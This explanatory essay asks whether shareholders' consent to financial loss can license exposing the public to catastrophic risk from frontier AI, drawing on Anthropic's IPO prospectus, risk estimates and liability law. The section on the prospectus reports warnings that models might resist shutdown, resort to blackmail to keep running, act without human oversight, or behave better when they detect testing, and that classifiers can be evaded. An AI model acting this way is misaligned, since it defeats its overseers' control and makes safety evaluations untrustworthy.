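# Investor consent and public consent to catastrophic risk from frontier AI

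## The two groups and the argument from consent

In discussions of artificial intelligence (AI), investor consent is the agreement people give by buying shares in the companies that develop the most advanced AI models. Senior people at some of those companies think the technology could cause a catastrophe. Investors choose to put a sum of money at risk, but people who own no shares face the same possible catastrophe without having chosen anything. The dispute is about whether the investors' choice makes any difference to what the companies may ethically do to everyone else.

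The dispute gained a concrete example in November 2026, when Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, first sold shares to the public. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that the prospectus warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". DMNews' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of “existential risks to humanity”* (2026) summarized the other group's complaint as "Nobody asked the rest of us."

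A *frontier AI company* develops the most capable general-purpose AI models. Examples are OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division. A *catastrophic risk* is a chance of death or damage on the scale of a society or more, such as the chance that a new strain of influenza kills millions. Extinction risk is the extreme case, in which everyone dies. *Equity* means ownership shares in a company, which rise and fall with its value and may or may not carry votes.

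The other terms come from moral philosophy. A person has a *claim* when others owe it to that person not to treat them in a certain way. For example, strangers owe it to a householder to stay out of the house. *Consent* is a voluntary and informed act by which a person gives up a claim of their own, so that what would have wronged them no longer does. A plumber does no wrong by entering the house once the householder has invited them in. *Risk imposition* means exposing someone to a chance of harm, whether or not the harm happens. A driver who speeds past a school imposes a risk on the children at the kerb even if none of them is hurt.

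### How large the developers think the risk is

In September 2025 the head of the news company Axios asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, for his "p(doom)", the industry's slang for the probability that AI destroys humanity. Amodei said he hated the term, then put the chance that things go "really, really badly" at 25% and the chance that they go "really, really well" at 75%, according to Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025). The 25% includes extinction but might also include a lasting dictatorship or an engineered plague that most people survive, though people often repeat it as a figure for extinction alone. Amodei named neither an event nor a date. The two numbers add up to 100%, leaving no room for a middling future, so he seems to have been dividing the possibilities roughly in two. His answer implies, if anything, that he puts the chance of extinction at no more than 25%.

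Evan Hubinger leads Alignment Science at Anthropic, the team that studies whether AI systems will keep behaving as people intend. On 9 September 2026, the day after his colleague Jacob Coxon resigned and accused OpenAI and Anthropic of "gambling with our lives", Hubinger wrote on X that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and added, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade". CBS News quoted the post in *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*. Hubinger also conceded in the post that the company had no plan yet for controlling superintelligence, meaning AI smarter than the smartest humans.

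Hubinger's figure specifies an event (everyone dies) and a period (ten years or so), but its scope is easy to overstate. Financial Express' *'AI could kill all humans'* pointed out that he gave it as a personal view, not Anthropic's official estimate, and that he later called the risk from currently available models low. The figure concerns systems that nobody has built yet. Some coverage also shortened the period. *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030*, a 2026 column in The Irish Times, asked whether there was any point in paying into a pension.

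Neither man's estimate is far from those of other prominent people in the field. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) listed Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize and did much of the early work on neural networks, at 10% to 20%, and Elon Musk at up to 20%.

Many people think that all such figures are baseless. Carissa Véliz, an Oxford philosopher who wrote a book on prediction, told The Irish Times that predictions are guesses, not facts, and that they are influenced by wishes. The published figures vary widely. In 2023 nine expert forecasters put the chance that an AI catastrophe kills most of humanity by 2200 at 30.5%. In a study of 89 "superforecasters", people with a better than average record of prediction, and other experts, the estimates were 0.38% for extinction by the end of this century and 2.1% for a disaster that kills at least a tenth of the population.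 Véliz suspects that the superforecasters are closer to the truth, but she thinks people disagree this much because "we are clueless".

*AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, a 2024 essay, argues that these probabilities lack what normally makes a probability trustworthy, because they are "not the result of a validated model or method". In *The problem with P(doom)*, the economics columnist Harford (2026) explains why the usual way of testing forecasters fails here. The forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock ties each prediction to something measurable, sets a deadline and waits, which nobody can do with human extinction. A newer Tetlock project has AI forecasters also predict smaller disasters, on the theory that these can teach us something about larger ones. The forecasters put the chance that AI kills around a billion people at under 0.5% by 2030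 and under 5% by 2050. Hinton, who called 10% "not unreasonable", added that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate".

These are good reasons not to treat Hubinger's 10% multiplied by eight billion lives as a measurement, but they do not show that the chance is negligible. If no validated method yields 10%, none yields one in a million either. Even the low estimates are not small by the standards people apply to their own lives, since 0.38% is roughly one chance in 260. The essay mainly warns that governments will restrict people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. A company that goes ahead also acts on a controversial belief, that the risk is low enough to run with other people's lives.

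### Who is vulnerable and who is responsible

MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* presents the results of a survey that asked 272 experts from 37 countries about the risks from AI, including who is vulnerable to them. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) describe the survey in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's ratings and reasons, and may then change their answers. The survey ran for three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 of the experts completed all three. The experts rated 24 kinds of AI risk, each rating only the kinds they knew about. They also gave seven types of actor separate scores from 1 to 5 for how vulnerable each is and for how responsible it is for dealing with the risk.

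The experts gave AI users and "affected stakeholders", a category that includes the general public, median vulnerability scores of 4 to 5 for nearly all of the 24 risks. The public's median responsibility scores were mostly 2 to 3. Developers of general-purpose AI scored 4 to 5 for responsibility and typically 3 to 4 for vulnerability, mainly to lawsuits, regulators and reputational damage. The experts also rated governments, regulators and standards bodies as highly responsible.

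The experts also gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if companies and governments carried on as they were. This supports Hubinger less than it may seem, because "catastrophic" here could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or comparable harm to things like democracy, and a financial loss of that size falls well short of a society-wide catastrophe. Saeri and colleagues note that forecasting tournaments with a threshold of 800 million deaths produced far lower figures, between 0.01% and 0.35% by 2030. They also warn that their panel consisted of AI risk specialists, some of them self-nominated, who may worry more than most people.

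The ratings of who is vulnerable and who is responsible seem more reliable, because they do not depend on anyone's guess at a probability, but they are limited evidence about consent. The survey's "responsibility" rating combined obligation, capability and causal influence, so a high score for developers does not mean that the experts thought developers were wronging anybody. The seven types of actor did not include shareholders. Saeri and colleagues also note that it is normal for the people who face a danger not to be the ones who manage it, as with airline passengers and people who live near a nuclear reactor. Aviation and nuclear power make up for this with binding standards, enforcement and liability, but the equivalents for AI are new or missing.

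### The argument

The complaint that nobody asked the rest of us can be set out as an argument with four premises and a conclusion.

1. Consent gives up only the claims of the person who consents.
2. Investors in frontier AI companies consent to financial loss.
3. Other people have claims against being exposed to a serious chance of death.
4. Those other people have not given up their claims.
5. So the investors' consent does not make the exposure permissible.

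Someone who thinks one person's agreement can bind another, as a parent's can bind a small child or an elected government's can bind its citizens, would reject (1). A utilitarian, who judges an act only by the total good and harm it is likely to do, would reject (3), because on that view nobody has claims of this kind. Someone who thinks people accept a technology tacitly, by using it or by voting for governments that allow it, would reject (4).

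(3) also assumes that building frontier AI exposes people to a serious chance of death, which Véliz and the other sceptics question. A person could agree that everyone has a claim against serious risks but deny that frontier AI poses one. Axios observed that almost nobody would tolerate a 10% risk from a plane, a drug or a nuclear reactor. The premise is hard to deny if the risk is 10%, but implausible if it is one in a billion, since every driver imposes more risk than that on the people he passes. The argument needs the true risk to be above the level that counts as serious, and nobody has fixed that level.

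The argument concludes only that the investors' agreement does not justify exposing the public to the risk. Something else might justify it, such as a government's decision or benefits great enough to outweigh the claims of the people exposed. Some people object that no one could collect consent from all of humanity, so a strict consent requirement would forbid almost everything. That is an objection to requiring the public's consent, and it does not show that investors can consent on the public's behalf.

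The premises are not equally important, either. If the utilitarian is right that nobody has a claim against the exposure, the investors' consent has nothing to remove and adds nothing to the companies' defence. If the public has consented tacitly, the defence rests on that consent and doesn't need the investors'. Only someone who rejects the first premise can hold that the investors' consent licensed a danger to anybody else. So a defender of the companies who points to the thousands of people who read the warning and bought the shares anyway has to explain how one adult's consent could remove another's claim. The second premise matters less than it seems to, because investors who agreed to risk their lives along with their money would still have given up only their own claims.

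A separate question is whether investors, by buying shares, agree to endanger others. Imagine a passenger who gets into a car with a drunk driver and pays for petrol. His willingness to take the risk does not affect the claims of pedestrians along the road. Whether he has joined in endangering them depends on things like what he knew, what effect his money had and whether the car would have gone anyway. One could accept the whole argument above and answer the question about investors either way.

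Dividing people into two groups is also a simplification, because the groups overlap. Investors would die in an extinction with everyone else. Buying shares changes how much money they stand to gain or lose but not the danger to their lives, so with respect to that danger they are members of the public. The Business Times' *The end might be nigh. Here, have some Anthropic shares* (2026) called the enthusiasm of Anthropic's first buyers "both perverse and sensible": if the fears are overblown, they live to enjoy the profits, and if the fears are right, nothing will matter.

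People without shares also stand to gain from AI. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) recalls his earlier hopes for enormous advances in biology, neuroscience and economic development, but also doubts that humanity is mature enough for the power it is about to receive. Business Today's *Dario Amodei vows to resist business pressure on AI safety* reported that, on the day the shares began trading, he said powerful AI working with people "could compress a century of scientific and medical progress into a decade". He had shares to sell when he made this forecast, and he added that the results so far were early. If it came true, the technology might save the life of a patient who never owned a share. That would be a reason to weigh the gains against the danger, but it would not mean she had consented to the danger. Similarly, a surgeon who operates on a competent adult without asking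 has operated without consent even if the patient recovers.

People can share a danger unequally, or without knowing that they share it. Véliz told The Irish Times that technology executives, with their fortunes and bunkers, may think they are more immune than they are. She compared them to the bankers of 2008, saying that "many people are gambling with other people's lives more than their own".

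## What a prospectus tells investors, and what they agree to lose

The second premise of the argument is that investors in frontier AI companies consent to financial loss. When a company sells shares to the American public, the main evidence of that consent is the *prospectus*, which the company must file with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) as part of a registration form called the S-1, and publish before it sells any shares. The Securities Act of 1933, which Congress passed after the crash of 1929, created this requirement. SEC staff check whether the company has disclosed what the rules require. They don't judge whether the shares are a good buy, and a company can lawfully sell shares in a bad business if it describes the business honestly.

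Every prospectus has a section of *risk factors*, which warn buyers of things that could reduce the value of their shares. If a company gets something important wrong in its registration form, or leaves out something buyers needed to know, people who bought the shares can sue under section 11 of the Securities Act without proving that the company meant to deceive them. They can recover no more than the offering price, and nothing if the company proves that they knew the truth when they bought.

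A company therefore has a selfish reason to warn people at length. An investor who has read that the company's chips come from Taiwan will struggle to complain if an earthquake there cuts off the supply. Jay Ritter, who studies initial public offerings (IPOs, a company's first sale of shares to the public) at the University of Florida, pointed out in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that companies commonly list a wide range of risks before they go public.

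Investors who buy after such warnings accept that they may lose what they paid. Anthropic sold its shares at $83 each, and they opened on the Nasdaq at $111.50 and closed the first day at $97.17, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). Someone who bought 100 shares at the opening price was down $1,433 by the close. Within days the price had fallen below $83, The Week's *Anthropic* reported, so even investors who had bought at the offer price had lost money on paper. A falling price alone does not give any of them grounds for complaint against the company.

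Buyers of Anthropic's shares also accepted some less common financial risks. Its seven founders keep control of just over half the votes, and Anthropic warned in a draft that their decisions might conflict with the company's "short-, medium-, or long-term financial interests", as The Standard's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* reported. Shareholders could not claim they had no warning if the founders shelved a profitable model they thought was dangerous and the shares fell by a third.

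The *scope* of a person's consent is the acts, risks and people it covers. For a buyer of Anthropic's shares, the scope is wide in the causes of loss it covers (bad luck, bad management and deliberate restraint) but narrow in the amount, because the most a buyer can lose on the shares is their price.

### What Anthropic warned buyers about

Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had confidentially sent the SEC a draft of its IPO filing. Reuters journalists saw a version in September, and Anthropic published the filing on 26 October. It kept amending the filing until two days before trading began. The last amendment, dated 17 November, was for 825 million shares at an assumed price of $74, according to Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic’s Founders Slipped A Chilling Warning Into Their IPO Letter* (2026). The company eventually sold 956 million shares.

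In the October version, risk factors fill 93 of 335 pages, or about 28%, according to an Associated Press report in Mint. SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, went public in June with 38 pages of risk factors out of 277, or about 14%, according to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*. In Anthropic's September draft, risk factors took up 80 of 261 pages and the description of the business took up 48.

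The page counts are weak evidence about danger. SpaceX mostly sells launches and satellite internet, and many of Anthropic's 93 pages are about chip supplies, key staff, opposition to data centres and dependence on a few large customers.

In the most quoted passage, Anthropic wrote that advanced AI systems in general "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" if people develop and operate them without enough safeguards and oversight. It added that the risk is greatest if the systems are "misused, replicated, weaponized, or allowed to operate with a high degree of autonomy". Headlines usually left out these conditions. Anthropic also wrote that advanced AI "could pose catastrophic or existential risks to society if not developed and deployed responsibly", a passage Michael Hiltzik quoted in his Los Angeles Times column, *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity*. Hiltzik took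 this to mean human extinction, but the wording also covers disasters that most people would survive.

Elsewhere in the filing, Anthropic warned that its own safeguards could fail, so the conditions don't mean that the danger comes only from other developers. It said it tries to reduce the risks but "there can be no assurance that our efforts will be successful". According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*, it also said that it makes judgement calls about whether a model is safe enough to release and can't guarantee that it will spot every capability it ought to restrict. It added that its own precautions might not be enough if other AI companies don't adopt similar ones.

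The filing covers misuse of the models for cyberattacks and for chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic tries to block such uses with classifiers, which are programs that scan requests and answers for dangerous content, and with checks on who its customers are. It warned that people may get around the classifiers, and that the classifiers may go out of date or be switched off by accident. The customer checks are stricter on some routes to the models than on others. Anthropic gave an example from September 2025, when it caught a hacking group working for the Chinese state using its programming tool, Claude Code, to try to break into about 30 organizations. A few of the break-ins succeeded.

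Anthropic's warnings about loss of control go further. Models might "resist shutdown" or resort to something like blackmail to keep themselves running. As people supervise them less, they could "take harmful actions independently and at scale without human intervention". Anthropic already uses its models to help build their successors, and warned that this could speed up progress "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models". A flaw in one model could also pass into the next, where it would be hard to find or repair.

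### How a danger to humanity becomes a danger to "our business"

Nearly all of these warnings end with the effect on the company's finances. Anthropic said that its models might develop too fast for it to put adequate safety measures in place, "which could increase the likelihood of safety incidents, regulatory intervention, or reputational harm", and that this "could adversely affect our business".

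Suppose a terrorist uses an Anthropic model to design a virus that kills 10,000 people. Corporate customers don't want their names next to the story, and they start to leave. Anthropic said that many of its customers have no long-term contract and can stop spending whenever they like. Then legislators restrict new models, so the company can't sell a model it has spent billions developing. It still has to pay for computing power, because it has signed roughly $500 billion of contracts that it cannot cancel. The families of the dead sue, and the company may not have enough insurance to pay them. Its profits and share price collapse.

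Anthropic warned that a serious incident involving "any frontier AI" could bring "public backlash, and sweeping regulatory responses" for the whole industry, even if the model belonged to a competitor.

In the risk factors, the 10,000 deaths matter because they could lower the share price. That is to be expected, since the SEC requires companies to disclose what makes an investment risky, and lawyers write the document accordingly. A month before the filing became public, the website The State of AI predicted that Anthropic would present catastrophic risk as regulatory exposure, reputational harm and liability. The prediction was mostly right, although the company mentioned existential risk more plainly than the website expected before turning to those consequences.

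Harm to the public can become a loss for investors when customers cancel, regulators issue rules or families sue, but none of this would happen if everyone died. The State of AI called a warning of human extinction "either the most material risk factor ever filed or a category error". It is probably a bit of both, because extinction would make the shares worthless but leave their owners no worse off than people who owned none.

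Warnings about what could reduce the value of shares are also a poor guide to dangers that would harm the public but benefit the company. Anthropic wrote that AI could "concentrate power and wealth in ways that could harm society", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic’s IPO pitch embraces AI’s promise and peril*. If Anthropic ended up with that power and wealth, its shares would presumably go up, so an investor who cares only about money would have no reason to fear that outcome.

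Financial analysts read the warnings in much the same way. Trevor Noren of Sage Road Research said in the Los Angeles Times article *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026) that the more immediate question was what "model misbehavior" meant for the company's ability to grow. That is the right question for an investor deciding whether to risk $83, but it doesn't address whether she should accept a risk to her children.

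### The founders' case and its critics

Anthropic's seven founders put a letter to prospective shareholders near the front of the prospectus. They named four broad dangers: misuse, loss of control, economic disruption and "authoritarian abuse", meaning governments that use AI to watch and repress their citizens. They wrote that anything as powerful as AI "can be used for ill as well as good" and that they had founded the company largely to help the world get the benefits and avoid the dangers.

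The founders' case for selling shares seems to be that somebody will build very powerful AI, and it is better if the people at the front of the field worry about safety, because they can study the most capable models and influence how others behave. On this view, staying at the front costs hundreds of billions of dollars, and the public markets are where a company can raise that much, so investors who buy the shares are helping. The founders came close to saying this outright when they closed the letter by telling buyers that everyone who owns the stock "becomes part of that effort".

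If the reasoning is sound, it suggests that the money will do some good. But it depends heavily on the claim that Anthropic's presence makes the race safer on balance, which the founders' critics deny. By the day before trading began, at least 80 researchers, executives and academics had signed what they called the "misanthropic statement", according to The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026). They accused the company of racing to be the first to build self-improving AI while warning that it could escape human control. One of them, the physicist Max Tegmark, said that Anthropic's leaders warn the public about self-improving AI but boast to prospective investors that it is their "competitive advantage".

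The blogger Mowshowitz (2026) made a related complaint about the October filing in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. On his reading, the core business plan is for AI to do more and more of the work of building better AI, and Anthropic tells investors that it will lose to its rivals if this fails. He says the filing mentions existential risk briefly and "only in the passive voice". He thinks the company wanted to claim a grand mission while sounding as normal as possible, and that it played the danger down "quite a lot".

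Mowshowitz has a point about the wording, even though the filing contains 93 pages of warnings and David Hsu of the Wharton business school told CBS News that it described something beyond "an ordinary technology risk". The most quoted sentence describes AI systems that "were misused" and "allowed to operate", without identifying who misused them or allowed them to operate. The quoted passages also give no probability or date, whereas Hubinger, from the same company, had publicly put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%.

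Lawyers may be unwilling to put one employee's guess into a document that buyers can sue over. That would explain why the draft leaves out the number, but not why it leaves out the fact that senior staff take extinction this seriously. Anthropic also gave no figure in the draft for its safety spending, describing the work only as "resource-intensive". In September it had said that about 6% of the computing power for its AI research went to safety work in a sample week in July.

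Other critics find the prospectus overexcited. The Nation's *The Gospel According to Anthropic* describes its tone as swinging between "dewy-eyed reverence" and omens of doom, and disputes Anthropic's claim that humans can now build intelligence. People who think AI is overhyped and people who think it may kill everyone can both find the prospectus misleading, for opposite reasons.

### What other companies have told their investors

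OpenAI gave its investors a stranger warning years earlier. In the agreement governing its for-profit arm, it told them that it would be wise to view any investment "in the spirit of a donation", because it was hard to know what role money would play after artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most economically valuable work as well as people can. It also warned them that they might lose their whole investment. These were private investors, mostly large and professional. OpenAI has since replaced that arrangement with ordinary equity.

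The donation warning is more candid than most risk factors, but it covers only the investor's money. An investor who accepts that a stake may be worth nothing because the world has changed beyond recognition has agreed to that loss. That agreement does not extend to everyone else who would have to live in the changed world.

OpenAI has not yet had to publish the same warning. It filed confidentially for an IPO in June 2026, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, later signalled that it would not go ahead while safety risks were mounting. In November it did not plan to go public until the following year, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic began trading after biggest IPO*. A confidential draft stays private until shortly before a company starts to market its shares, so outsiders can't yet compare OpenAI's risk factors with Anthropic's.

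Alphabet (Google's parent company), Microsoft and Meta went public long before anyone built a frontier model, and they update their risk factors in annual reports. In the reports they filed in 2025, they treated AI as an ordinary business risk: biased data, harmful or inaccurate output, lawsuits, new regulation, and heavy spending that might never pay off. Reuters thought that few companies, if any, had ever suggested in a filing that their product could lead to human extinction.

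Google and Anthropic build similar systems, and the difference in their warnings has more to do with who wrote them and when, so it isn't good evidence that Google's models are safer. Someone who bought Google shares in 2010 for the search business has been an investor in frontier AI for years without ever getting a warning like Anthropic's. If investors must read such a warning to give informed consent, many owners of frontier AI companies haven't given it.

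### What the public is told

Anthropic's filing is on the SEC's website, so people who never buy shares can read the same warnings as investors. Frontier AI companies also publish *system cards* with new models. These reports describe the company's tests, such as whether the model helps people make biological weapons or tries to deceive its testers. Companies began publishing system cards voluntarily.

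California made part of this practice mandatory with SB 53, enacted in September 2025. Large developers, defined as those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk, and a report whenever they release a new frontier model. The law counts a single incident as catastrophic if it kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage, a threshold far below a society-wide disaster. It also forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which gives the public a protection similar to the one investors have had since 1933.

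The resemblance does not extend to enforcement. An investor who loses money because of a misleading prospectus can sue the company. Only the state's attorney general can seek penalties under SB 53, up to $1 million for each violation, so a Californian who learns that a company misled her about a danger to her life depends on the attorney general to act. The public also sees less than the state does. Developers must report serious safety incidents to California's emergency services office and send it summaries of the risks from models they use only in-house, but those summaries are exempt from the state's public records law.

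New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, imposes similar duties and gives companies 72 hours to report a safety incident. It takes effect in January 2027, too late for Anthropic's offering.

Even if all of these laws worked perfectly and every adult on earth had read every system card, the companies would only have given *notice*, which means telling people about a risk. Consent has to come from the people themselves, and they must have been able to refuse.

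Notice sometimes leads to consent. A swimmer who reads a sign warning of strong currents and goes in anyway has accepted the danger. She would have missed only a swim by staying on the beach. But if the owner of a weak dam puts up warning signs in the town below, the residents don't accept the danger by staying in their homes. Moving away is a lot to ask of people who did nothing to weaken the dam, and nobody can move away from a danger to all of humanity.

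Only prospective investors can use Anthropic's warning to protect themselves. A person who dislikes what she reads in the prospectus can keep her $83 and avoid the financial risk. A farmer in Kenya who reads the same page can't do anything comparable about the risk to his life. The warning is still valuable because it lets people like him complain, and the signatories of the misanthropic statement used Anthropic's own warnings against the company. It would be perverse to treat a warning that makes people object as evidence that they agreed.

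### Whether the investors' consent is informed

Consent normally has to be informed, and Anthropic has admitted that it lacks some of the relevant information. Companies test their models for dangerous behaviour before releasing them, but a model that recognizes a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use. Anthropic wrote in its draft that this possibility "creates a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety". It added that models sometimes develop unexpected abilities in training, which may go unnoticed until after release.

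Investors can give informed consent to buying the shares even though the seller doesn't know how dangerous the product is, because informed consent doesn't require certainty. Patients join early trials of new drugs before anyone knows the side effects. Their consent can be valid if the doctors tell them honestly that the side effects are unknown, because they then know they are accepting a risk with unknown odds.

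Investors are in an easier position than those patients because they know the most they can lose. Someone who buys ten shares at $83 knows she can lose at most $830. She doesn't know how likely a total loss is, but people who buy shares in young companies never do. If she can afford to lose $830 and the company has been honest about what it doesn't know, she has given informed consent to losing the money.

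Mowshowitz's complaint could matter for the honesty condition. If Anthropic's leaders privately thought the danger much greater than the prospectus suggests, and a reasonable buyer would have wanted to know, the consent of people who relied on the prospectus would be defective even as consent to financial loss. Nobody has shown this. Before the sale, Hubinger's estimate was public and newspapers around the world had quoted the line about existential risks, so buyers who were paying much attention would have heard that some people at Anthropic feared an existential catastrophe.

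Many buyers no doubt didn't read the filing, and Mowshowitz himself says such documents are mostly boilerplate. This probably doesn't matter when buyers can lose only a limited sum, as people can choose to buy something without reading the warnings. It would matter a great deal if the company tried to use the purchase as proof that the buyer had accepted something larger, such as a chance of her own death. That loss has no monetary limit, the company can't say how likely it is, and a sentence among 93 pages about chips and contracts is a poor way to ask for her consent.

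The investor had no choice about the danger to her life, because turning down the shares would not have changed it. The prospectus warned her about the risks to both her money and her life, but she could refuse only the financial risk. The farmer was also warned of the danger to life and could not refuse it either.

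## How much of a catastrophe shareholders would pay for

Under *limited liability*, the legal rule that shareholders don't have to pay their company's debts, investors can lose no more than the price of their shares, however much damage the company does. The company itself is still liable for the full amount. If a court orders it to pay $50 billion and it can't, it goes bankrupt. Its creditors divide whatever is left and can't pursue the shareholders for the rest.

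Limited liability has exceptions. A court may make owners pay if they used the company as a sham, for example by emptying its bank account into their own. A shareholder who personally injures someone is also liable. Neither exception affects a person who bought 100 shares through an app, and neither would normally affect a large corporate owner. At the offer price, Amazon and Google each held a stake in Anthropic worth more than $100 billion, according to The Tech Portal. If Anthropic went bankrupt after a disaster, both would lose their stakes, but the victims could not collect from Google's advertising business merely because Google owned shares.

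The investors' agreement to lose a limited sum therefore also limits what anyone can collect from them.

### Harms a company can pay for and harms it can't

Some of the harm AI companies do is small enough to pay for. Semafor's *Insurers grapple with covering AI claims* (2025) reported that a judge had given preliminary approval that year to a settlement in which Anthropic would pay authors $1.5 billion. Anthropic had raised $32 billion by then, and some of the payment was to come from its own funds. OpenAI, which authors and newspapers were also suing, was considering using investors' money for settlements because its insurers would not fully cover the risks. Its insurance cover may have been as much as $300 million, though accounts differed. In cases like these, investors' consent does some good for other people, because money the investors agreed to risk goes to those with claims against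 the company.

By the end of September 2026 Anthropic had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments, so it could have paid for much more. American regulators value preventing a death at roughly $13 million when they decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost. Courts don't award damages that way, but the figure gives a sense of scale. At that value, an engineered virus that killed 10,000 people would do about $130 billion of harm, nearly all of Anthropic's cash. A million deaths would come to $13 trillion, while the company was worth about $1.1 trillion at $83 a share, or $1.5 trillion counting shares that could still be claimed through options and similar rights.

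If a company does more harm than it can pay for, it pays what it has and the victims bear the rest. After human extinction, no one would be left to pay or collect compensation. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) compares frontier AI with nuclear power because an accident in either field could do more harm than the industry could compensate. It notes that the legal cap on what nuclear operators must pay does not limit the harm.

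### An invented gamble

Imagine a company worth $1.5 trillion that is deciding whether to build a new model. The model has a 90% chance of working and adding $1 trillion to the company's value, and a 10% chance of doing $10 trillion of harm to outsiders. These numbers are invented. Assume for now that the victims could seize everything the company is worth.

| | The model works (90%) | The model does harm (10%) | Average |
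|---|---|---|---|
| Shareholders | +$1 trillion | −$1.5 trillion | +$0.75 trillion |
| Outsiders | $0 | −$8.5 trillion | −$0.85 trillion |
| Everyone | +$1 trillion | −$10 trillion | −$0.1 trillion |

The shareholders gain $0.75 trillion on average (90% of $1 trillion minus 10% of $1.5 trillion), which is half the value of the company, so a board that cared only about them would go ahead. If the model goes wrong, outsiders suffer $10 trillion of harm and recover $1.5 trillion, leaving them with a loss of $8.5 trillion. Since this has a 10% chance of happening, their average loss is $0.85 trillion.

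The board would also have no financial reason to ask how bad the disaster could get. If the harm were $2 trillion instead of $10 trillion, the gamble would produce an average net gain of $0.7 trillion for everyone combined. The shareholders' average gain would still be $0.75 trillion, because $2 trillion is already enough to wipe them out.

The example leaves out benefits to users, which could easily change the total. If users gained a little over $0.11 trillion when the model worked, the gamble would be worth taking for everyone combined. If they gained about $0.95 trillion, outsiders as a group would also come out ahead. Gains that large are plausible, since people who buy a useful product usually get more out of it than they paid. But the patients the model cures may not be the people the accident kills, so an average gain to outsiders does not compensate the victims.

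Assuming that victims could seize $1.5 trillion makes the outcome look too favourable to them. A company's market value is mostly what buyers will pay for its future profits, and a company that has just done $10 trillion of damage can expect few. If the victims could seize only a sum like Anthropic's $131.8 billion, the shareholders' average would not change, because their shares would be worthless either way. The outsiders' average loss would rise to about $0.99 trillion. The total would fall to a loss of about $0.24 trillion, because most of the company's value would vanish in the disaster instead of passing to the victims.

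Victims would also have to compete with other creditors for the money. Anthropic had committed to about $895.4 billion of purchases, including leases, nearly all for computing power and infrastructure. Suppliers can claim for broken contracts, and lenders with collateral usually get paid before injured people do. Johns-Manville, an American asbestos manufacturer, filed for bankruptcy in 1982 because of claims from people its products had made ill. The trust set up to compensate them has for decades paid only a small fraction of each claim's value.

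Real directors may refuse a gamble that would pay off for shareholders. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh other people's interests alongside shareholders' returns, and its founders have the votes to turn the gamble down. The example shows only that they would have no reason to refuse based on shareholders' returns alone.

### Why extinction drops out of the decision to buy

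The risk of extinction has even less effect on an investor's decision than the risk of a $10 trillion disaster. Suppose an investor has $83 and can buy either a share or government bonds. If humanity survives, she expects the share to be worth $100 in ten years and the bonds $95. Let *q* be the probability of extinction in that time. Money is worth nothing to her if everyone is dead, so on average the share is worth (1 − *q*) × $100 to her and the bonds (1 − *q*) × $95.

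The factor (1 − *q*) multiplies both options, so it cancels. If *q* is 1%, she is comparing $99 with $94.05. If *q* is 50%, she is comparing $50 with $47.50. The share is better at any *q* below 100%.

She may still care about extinction. She may have children and think their deaths would be the worst thing that could happen. But as long as her purchase does not change *q*, that loss is equally likely whether she buys the share or the bonds, so it also cancels. Whether her purchase changes *q* depends partly on how much of her money ends up funding the company's work.

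The chance that this one company fails while the world carries on does not cancel out. If there is a 10% chance that the company goes bankrupt, the share is worth $90 to her on average and the bonds are still worth $95, so she should buy the bonds. We can therefore learn something from share prices about how investors see ordinary business failure, including failure caused by lawsuits after an accident that most people survive, but not about how they see extinction. Two buyers who agree about Anthropic's profits should pay the same price for a share even if one thinks extinction is impossible and the other is as worried about it as Evan Hubinger.

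Before Anthropic's sale, investors had reportedly ordered several times as many shares as the company was offering, according to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*. The orders don't show whether well-informed investors accepted the existential risks they were warned about or dismissed the warning, because people who took the risks seriously would have had the same financial reason to buy as those who didn't.

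#### What savings might reveal

The cancellation works because shares and bonds both pay out later. But a person can enjoy a holiday this summer whatever happens in ten years, so someone who thinks extinction is likely has a reason to save less, but no reason to prefer bonds to shares.

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued in 2023 that expecting transformative AI should raise real interest rates (interest rates after inflation). People who expected AI to make them much richer would want to borrow against their future wealth, and people who expected it to kill them would want to spend now. In either case lenders would be harder to find, and rates would have to rise to attract them. Since 30- to 50-year real interest rates were low, the three economists concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely to arrive in that time or the markets were badly wrong about it.

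A standard formula in economics gives an idea of how large the effect of extinction would be:

*r* = *ρ* + *δ* + *γg*

Here *r* is the real interest rate, *ρ* is how impatient people are, *δ* is the yearly chance that everyone dies, *g* is the growth rate of consumption, and *γ* is how quickly extra consumption loses its appeal as people get richer. A 10% chance of extinction over a decade is roughly 1% a year, so if every saver shared Hubinger's fear, real interest rates would be about one percentage point higher. Long-term rates can move that much for many other reasons. Faster growth would have a larger effect, since a rise in growth from 2% to 11% would raise rates by nine points if *γ* were 1. It would therefore be hard to tell from a rise in interest rates whether savers expected extinction.

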